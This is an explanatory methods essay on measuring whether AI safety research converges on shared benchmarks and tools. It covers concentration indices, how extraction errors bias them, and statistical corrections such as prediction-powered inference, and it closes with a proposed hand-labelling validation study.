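Researchers have studied benchmarks more closely than any other shared tool. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 benchmarks by hand. They found that 81% test only for known types of risk, 79% mainly report a simple rate such as the share of attacks that succeed, and 89% use fixed test data. In 68%, the tested model gives a single reply instead of holding a conversation.

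These results suggest that people who design safety benchmarks follow a common pattern. A program that extracts names would miss this similarity, because "the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused" is a shared measure but not a named tool. Yu and colleagues describe all the benchmarks together, so their percentages don't show whether designs are becoming more alike. The percentages also don't show which benchmarks other researchers use, because a benchmark that nobody ever ran counts as much as TruthfulQA.

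Chu and colleagues looked more directly at adoption. They studied 31 benchmarks published in the two years after ChatGPT's release, covering hallucination in language models and two kinds of attack on them, jailbreaks and prompt injection. No central record shows which benchmarks researchers use, so Chu and colleagues relied on citations and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

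These measures reflect attention more than use. The rank correlation between citations per day and stars per day was only 0.47, so the two would often rank a pair of benchmarks differently. Citations per day correlated more strongly, at 0.71, with the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors. The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has. Famous authors may build better benchmarks, but people may also cite a benchmark because they recognize its authors' names.

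Chu and colleagues also used 382 other papers on the same topics for comparison. Searching those papers for the names of the 31 benchmarks, and checking which ones their authors ran, would have measured use much better than citations did. They found official code for only 44% of the 382 papers, so searching the code alone could have missed most of the papers that used the benchmarks.

Two researchers tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Going by the percentages, 12 of the 31 benchmarks ran as published, 9 ran after changes, 3 didn't run and 7 had no code to run. Chu and colleagues say that 61% of the repositories need changes, but that figure seems to include the benchmarks without code. Half of the 24 with code ran unmodified. They are still right to be concerned about the changes, because groups that repair the same benchmark differently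 end up running different tests.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have extracted tools, datasets or methods from AI safety papers to measure convergence. An arXiv search for papers from June 2025 onwards found reviews and catalogues of benchmarks, such as Solanke's list of 195, but no such study. The search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed one.

The closest thing to a measurement of shared methods in AI safety is a database that its author had Claude build. The author wanted to make datasets easier to find and to be able to look up every paper on a technique such as sparse autoencoders. Counting the database's tags by year would give a quick first look at whether researchers are converging on the same methods, but the author reports no test of the tags' accuracy. One commenter thought that tags such as "adversarial robustness" were too broad. The tags may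 also be inconsistent, because the author switched to a cheaper version of Claude partway through.

The conference tracker may be a better starting point. Its team searched about 2,300 safety papers for the names of organisations and funders, then used a language model to classify each name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. The same approach could be used to find the names of tools and classify whether the authors used, made or only discussed them. That search would have to cover each full paper, because the existing one looked for organisations only on the first page and in the acknowledgements.

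## How convergence is computed, and how extraction errors distort it

An extraction program produces a table of which AI safety papers used which tools. To look for convergence, researchers reduce each year's table to a number and see whether it rises. Several measures are possible, and they can move in opposite directions. Errors in the table can also change them when no researcher has changed tools.

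In a hypothetical field of 100 papers, each paper uses exactly one of four tools: 40 use tool A, 30 use B, 20 use C and 10 use D.

### Four measures of sharing

The *Herfindahl index*, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

For the invented field, that is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. The index is 1 when every paper uses the same tool, and its minimum is 1 divided by the number of tools. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, pointed out that this sum is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population belong to the same group. Two papers picked at random from the invented field therefore use the same tool about 30% of the time.

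The *Gini coefficient*, best known from studies of income, measures how unequal the tools are in popularity. Koch and colleagues, who applied it to the datasets in Papers with Code, used the formula

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the number of papers that use tool i, n is the number of tools and x̄ is the average number of papers per tool. In the invented field, the differences between the six pairs of tools add up to 100. The formula counts each pair twice, so G = 200 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.25. This version runs low when there are few tools, so Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1), which gives 0.33 here.

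*Top-ten overlap* is the fraction of a paper's tools that are among the ten most used in the field, averaged over all papers. The invented field has only four tools, so this example uses the top two instead. 70 papers score 1 and 30 score 0, which gives a mean of 0.70.

*Subfield overlap* compares tool use in two parts of a field. One simple version is Σ aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are tool i's shares in the two subfields. This is the chance that a random paper from one subfield uses the same tool as a random paper from the other. The overlap is zero if the subfields have no tools in common. If both had the same shares as the invented field, it would be 0.30, which is also the chance that two random papers within either subfield use the same tool.

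| Measure | What it would call convergence |
|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | More of the field's use goes to a few tools |
| Gini coefficient | Popular tools pull further ahead of unpopular ones |
| Top-ten overlap | The average paper relies more on the field's favourites |
| Subfield overlap | Different kinds of researchers start using the same tools |

The Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient can give opposite results. If a field had only one tool and every paper used it, the Herfindahl index would be 1, but the Gini coefficient would be 0 because no tool would be less popular than another. *LAND* (Cohen and Marcireau, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient for citations to datasets in neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system. The coefficient was 0 until 2015, when the field had only one public dataset, and reached 0.65 in 2025, when it had more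 than 400. Inequality did rise, but it would be odd to call this convergence when the field went from one dataset to hundreds, and the Herfindahl index would have started at 1 and could only fall.

The Gini coefficient also depends on whether unused tools are included. Cohen and Marcireau included every dataset that was at least a year old, cited or not, while Koch and colleagues included only datasets that other people had used. Adding four tools that nobody uses to the invented field would raise its Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.71 and leave the Herfindahl index at 0.30.

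Both measures can understate convergence when papers use several tools. If all 100 papers started using all four tools, each tool would account for a quarter of the total use. The Herfindahl index would fall to 0.25 and the Gini coefficient to 0, even though every pair of papers would share all four tools. AI safety papers often use several benchmarks, so it's worth adding the share of pairs of papers that have at least one tool in common.

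### A field that did not converge

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the use of datasets in its field as both a "strong concentration" and a "marked fragmentation". The same counts support both descriptions, since a few datasets are very popular and many others are rarely used. But readers can't tell from either description whether a typical paper shares a dataset with related papers.

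*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, the May 2026 study of AI models for satellite images and maps, comes closer to answering that question. The team started with papers from two surveys and added others through citations, keyword searches and expert suggestions. They had the LaTeX source for 140 of the 152 papers, which avoided most of the trouble with tables in PDFs, and converted the other 12 with the parser Docling.

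After language models had extracted the benchmarks from each paper, the team merged different names for the same benchmark and removed sources of labels that weren't tests, such as a US government map of crops. The list of benchmarks was the most reliable part of the extracted record. The five people who checked a sample of the papers agreed with one another 96% of the time on the list, and a majority accepted it for every paper in the sample.

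| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinct benchmarks | 401 |
| Evaluations (uses of a benchmark) | 1,046 |
| Share of evaluations on the three most-used benchmarks | 10.6% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.51 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.55) |
| Mean overlap with the ten most-used benchmarks | 0.27 (0.23 to 0.32) |
| Papers that used none of the ten | 50 of 143 (35%) |

The team concluded that the field was not converging on shared benchmarks, and the overlap figures support this. The Gini coefficient of 0.51 would have been hard to interpret alone, because it isn't far below the median of 0.60 that led Koch and colleagues to describe machine-learning tasks as heavily concentrated. The team did not report a Herfindahl index, but the 10.6% figure means it is below 0.04, so two evaluations picked at random would be on the same benchmark less than 4% of the time.

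A paper that runs only EuroSAT, the most popular benchmark, has a top-ten overlap of 1. A paper that runs all ten of the most popular benchmarks and ten others scores 0.5, even though it is much easier to compare with the rest of the field. The share of papers with no overlap doesn't have this problem, and it is probably the most useful number in the study.

The evidence about change over time is weaker. The yearly Gini coefficient was stable after 2023, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. But those counts aren't adjusted for how many papers came out each year, and other papers have had little time to use a benchmark from 2025.

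The team also tested how much the results depended on which papers the corpus included. Of the 70 papers that call their own model a foundation model, 41% had no overlap with the top ten, compared with 29% of the 87 papers from major journals and conferences. The conclusion holds for both groups, but the 12-point difference is as large as many trends that researchers might hope to detect in AI safety.

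For training data, the measured convergence depended on whether the comparison was between individual datasets or combinations of datasets. The most popular dataset appeared in nine papers, which suggests a little sharing, but 94 of the 126 papers that named their data trained on a combination that no other paper used.

### Split names and missed tools

Extraction errors can change these measures a great deal. Suppose tool A in the invented field has two names, and the program lists them as separate tools with 20 papers each. The Herfindahl index falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.20. Both changes make the field look less united than it is. If the program instead treats C and D as one tool, the Herfindahl index rises from 0.30 to 0.34, which makes the field look more united than it is.

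When the program splits one tool into several, the split is often uneven, and the two measures then move in opposite directions. Suppose it identifies tool A correctly in 37 papers but lists three odd spellings of it as separate tools with one paper each. The Herfindahl index drops slightly, to 0.28, while the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.62 because the field now appears to have three extra, rarely used tools. A researcher relying on the Gini coefficient could mistake typing errors for strong concentration.

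Missed tools cause a different distortion if the program misses some more often than others. Programs tend to be worse at finding new and rare names, so recall might look like this:

| Tool | Papers that use it | Recall | Papers found | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 47% |
| B | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 36% |
| C | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 13% |
| D | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 4% |

The Herfindahl index calculated from the papers found is 0.37. This makes the field look more concentrated than it is, because the program missed most of the evidence for the less popular tools.

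If recall were 0.8 for every tool, the program would find 32, 24, 16 and 8 papers on average. The expected shares would not change, so the Herfindahl index would stay close to 0.30. A program with mediocre recall can therefore still give a good estimate of the index if its recall is the same for every tool.

Measures based on pairs of papers don't have this property. The program detects a shared tool only if it finds the tool in both papers, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time if the misses are independent. The share of pairs that appear to have a tool in common would fall from about 30% to 19%. Raising recall from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring the figure up to 24%, and that increase could easily be mistaken for convergence.

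### How a steady field can seem to change

A constant error mostly affects the level of a measure, but an error that changes from year to year can create a false trend. Suppose 20% of papers use a certain tool every year. If the program's recall for the tool is 0.6 in the first year and 0.9 in the last, it finds the tool in 12% of papers in the first year and 18% in the last, so the tool's use seems to have grown by half.

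Running the same version of the program on every year's papers keeps upgrades from affecting recall, but recall can still change as the papers change. Authors might start naming a library in the main text instead of an appendix, or they might stop explaining what a tool is once it is well known, which removes some of the clues the program uses to detect it.

Changes in what the field studies can have the same effect without any extraction errors. If a field has two equally large subfields, each with a single tool that the other never uses, the Herfindahl index for the whole field is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If one subfield grows to 80% of the papers, the index rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, even though no researcher has switched tools and the subfields still share none.

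The index for a field with two subfields separates into parts:

H = w²H₁ + (1 − w)²H₂ + 2w(1 − w)O

Here w is the first subfield's share of the papers, H₁ and H₂ are the indices within the subfields, and O is the overlap between the subfields. In the example, H₁ and H₂ stay at 1 and O stays at 0, so the whole increase comes from w. Reporting the parts separately would show this, and calculating every year's index with the same w would remove the effect. The effect matters for AI safety because interpretability research has grown rapidly.

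However, a study of overlap between small subfields may have too little data. Koch and colleagues examined whether borrowing datasets from other tasks had become more common, but many tasks had no borrowed or newly created datasets in a given year, and the researchers couldn't establish a trend in either direction.

Growth in the number of papers can also create a trend. Five papers drawn at random from the invented field would together use 2.8 different tools on average, and 20 papers would use 3.9. A real field has many rare tools, so the number of distinct names keeps rising as the literature grows, even if researchers' habits stay the same.

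Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted the distinct phrases in the titles of 20 million articles and dealt with this problem by comparing samples of equal size. Each sample had 10,000 phrases, from about 3,000 articles. Dividing the number of distinct phrases by the total doesn't solve the problem, because that ratio also depends on the amount of text. Fixing the number of phrases rather than articles also allowed for changes in title length. Samples with fewer than about 1,000 phrases were too small for the method.

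The adjustment can make a large difference. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) applies a related method to papers on language processing. The number of papers grew exponentially, but the number of distinct entities in samples of equal size rose much more slowly.

The Herfindahl index has the opposite problem, because it tends to be too high in small samples. If the true value is H, the average value in a sample of N papers is H + (1 − H)/N. A field with a true index of 0.30 would score about 0.38 with nine papers and 0.30 with 999. Those are the numbers of safety papers in the conference tracker for 2019 and 2026, so growth alone could make AI safety look as if it were drifting apart. Simpson's 1949 article gives a version without this bias:

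Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where nᵢ is the number of papers that use tool i. With only nine papers, the result would still be very uncertain.

### Correcting the counts

Social scientists who classify text automatically face the same errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviews 48 studies that used automatic classification and reports that researchers largely ignored how these errors affected their results. Correcting for the errors requires a hand-labelled set of papers, including papers in which the program found nothing. The labels show how often the program is wrong, and a formula uses those error rates to adjust the count for all the papers.

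The oldest formula, the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, comes from medical testing. It uses two properties of the program. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, here the share of papers using a tool that the program identifies. *Specificity* is the share of papers not using the tool that the program correctly leaves out. If π is the true share of papers that use the tool, then the share the program reports is

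p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Take the tool that 20% of papers use every year, and suppose the program also wrongly reports it in 2% of the papers that don't use it. The program then reports the tool in 13.6% of papers in the first year and 19.6% in the last. The correction recovers the truth in both years:

- First year: (0.136 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.116 / 0.58 = 20%.
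- Last year: (0.196 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.176 / 0.88 = 20%.

This correction works because it uses a separate sensitivity for each year. Labelling papers is slow, so a study might measure sensitivity once and use it for every year. With the average value of 0.75, the corrected figures would be 16% and 24%, a false rise of eight points, compared with six in the uncorrected data.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when language models grade other models' answers. If a grader judges one model's answers more accurately than another's, applying the same correction to both can make the comparison worse. In simulations with a weak grader, the corrected result was less accurate than the uncorrected one when this difference in accuracy was large enough. In a test with biology questions, the shared correction favoured the wrong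 model with high apparent confidence.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small for a weak program, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. In the biology test, it was only 0.09 for one grader and model, which multiplies such errors by about 11. A program this poor needs replacing, because no correction will make its count trustworthy.

The correction is also less reliable for rare tools. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model with a specificity of 0.968, which would report false matches 3.2% of the time even if there were no true ones. The team set the estimate to zero whenever the reported share fell below 3.2%. Many AI safety tools probably appear in fewer than 3% of papers, so their estimates could also be set to zero if the extraction program had the same specificity.

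The correction also fails if the program finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker for AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch of conversations, the checker raised no alarms despite real faults, and reweighting zero alarms could not show how many faults there were. The study's corrected figures were also only rough, because it had measured the checker's recall for types of fault, while the formula required recall for individual turns in a conversation. Similarly, correcting a count of AI safety papers requires recall per paper, not recall per mention.

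*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the program's average for the unlabelled papers and adds the average correction from the labelled ones, where each correction is the human label minus the program's output. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this gives valid confidence intervals whatever program made the predictions.

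For example, suppose the program reports a tool in 13.6% of a year's unlabelled papers. People then label 200 random papers from the same year and find the tool in 40 of them (20%), while the program finds it in 27 (13.5%). The program's figure for the labelled papers is 6.5 percentage points too low, so we add 6.5 points to 13.6% and estimate that 20.1% of the year's papers mention the tool.

A more accurate extraction program reduces the number of papers that people have to label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the program's output and the human labels. For a tool used by 20% of papers and a program with a specificity of 0.98, the paper's formulas give a saving of 46% at a sensitivity of 0.6 and 79% at 0.9.

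The formulas also show how many papers researchers would need to label to compare two years. Without a program, they would need to label about 290 papers from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. With the better program and 1,000 papers in each year, they would need about 80. Detecting a rise half as large without the program would take about four times as many labels, so detecting small trends may be impractical.

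The basic method can do worse than hand labels alone if the program is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that gives less weight to poor predictions, and said it would always improve on the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is true only for large samples. With few labels, the new version does worse than the labels alone unless the program's output correlates closely enough with the truth.

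The labelled papers also have to be a random sample of the papers being counted. Labels from 2024 can't correct a count for 2026 if the program's errors have changed, and labelling only the papers in which the program found a tool wouldn't show how often it misses one. The developers shouldn't tune the program on the labelled papers either, because it would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest. For a tool used by 2% of papers, a random sample of 80 would include only one or two that use it, which is too few for either correction.

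### A validation design for AI safety papers

Research on car crashes offers a good method for counting mentions of rare tools. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) estimated how many of 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports mentioned a pregnant person involved in the crash. A text search flagged 6,840 reports, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them. They then ran the same model on about half a million of the remaining reports to estimate how many the search had missed. People who couldn't see the model's answers checked a sample, and the final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

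The search was essential because pregnancy appeared in only about one report in a thousand. Even a model with a specificity of 0.999 would have produced about 5,000 false matches if it had read every report. Rafe and Das also noted that the reports recorded at most about 3% of the pregnant drivers they would have expected in crashes in any year, so their count of pregnant drivers was very poor even though it matched what officers wrote almost perfectly. Similarly, hand labels based on AI safety papers can correct the program's mistakes but can't recover tools that the authors never named.

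A study of AI safety could combine this approach with prediction-powered inference:

1. Start with the conference tracker's 2,113 safety papers from 2024 to 2026, since earlier years have too few. Sort them into four groups: interpretability, alignment training and oversight, attacks and defences, and everything else.
2. Make a list of about 40 tools, benchmarks and techniques, with their former names. Take names from every year so that the list doesn't favour recent ones, and leave out general software such as PyTorch.
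3. Run one version of one program on the full text of every paper to record which of the 40 the authors used.
4. Pick 25 random papers from each group in each year, 300 in all. People read them without seeing the program's output and record which tools the authors used, including any that aren't on the list. Two people label 60 of the papers separately to measure agreement.
5. For rare tools of special interest, have people check every paper in which the program reports the tool or a plain text search finds its name.
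6. Compare the program's recall across groups and years, then correct each group and year with its own labels.
7. Calculate the share of pairs of papers that have a tool in common, both within and between groups. The same correction works for pairs, and 25 labelled papers form 300 of them.
8. Combine the groups in the same proportions for every year. For counts of distinct tools, use random samples of equal size.
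9. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with papers redrawn at random to get confidence intervals. Redraw whole papers rather than pairs or mentions, because one unusual paper affects many pairs.

The labelling would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person, at the rate Schindler and Dietze reported for software mentions. It might go faster, because the labellers wouldn't have to mark every mention.

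If the average paper uses four of the listed tools, each set of 25 papers would contain about 100 uses. That is enough to distinguish a recall of 0.6 from 0.9, but not 0.80 from 0.85. With 100 labelled papers per year and a good extraction program, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one tool's use from 20% to 30% of papers between 2024 and 2026, and a lower chance of detecting smaller changes.

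The researchers should decide what counts as convergence before they see the results. One reasonable standard is a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of same-group pairs that have a tool in common, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. They should report pairs from different groups separately, since each group could settle on its own tools while the field stayed divided.

They could also test the whole procedure on an artificial field that never changes. They would use copies of the hand-labelled 2024 papers for all three years, then delete some of the recorded uses from each copy to match the program's recall in that year. Any trend that remained in the corrected results would have to come from the procedure.
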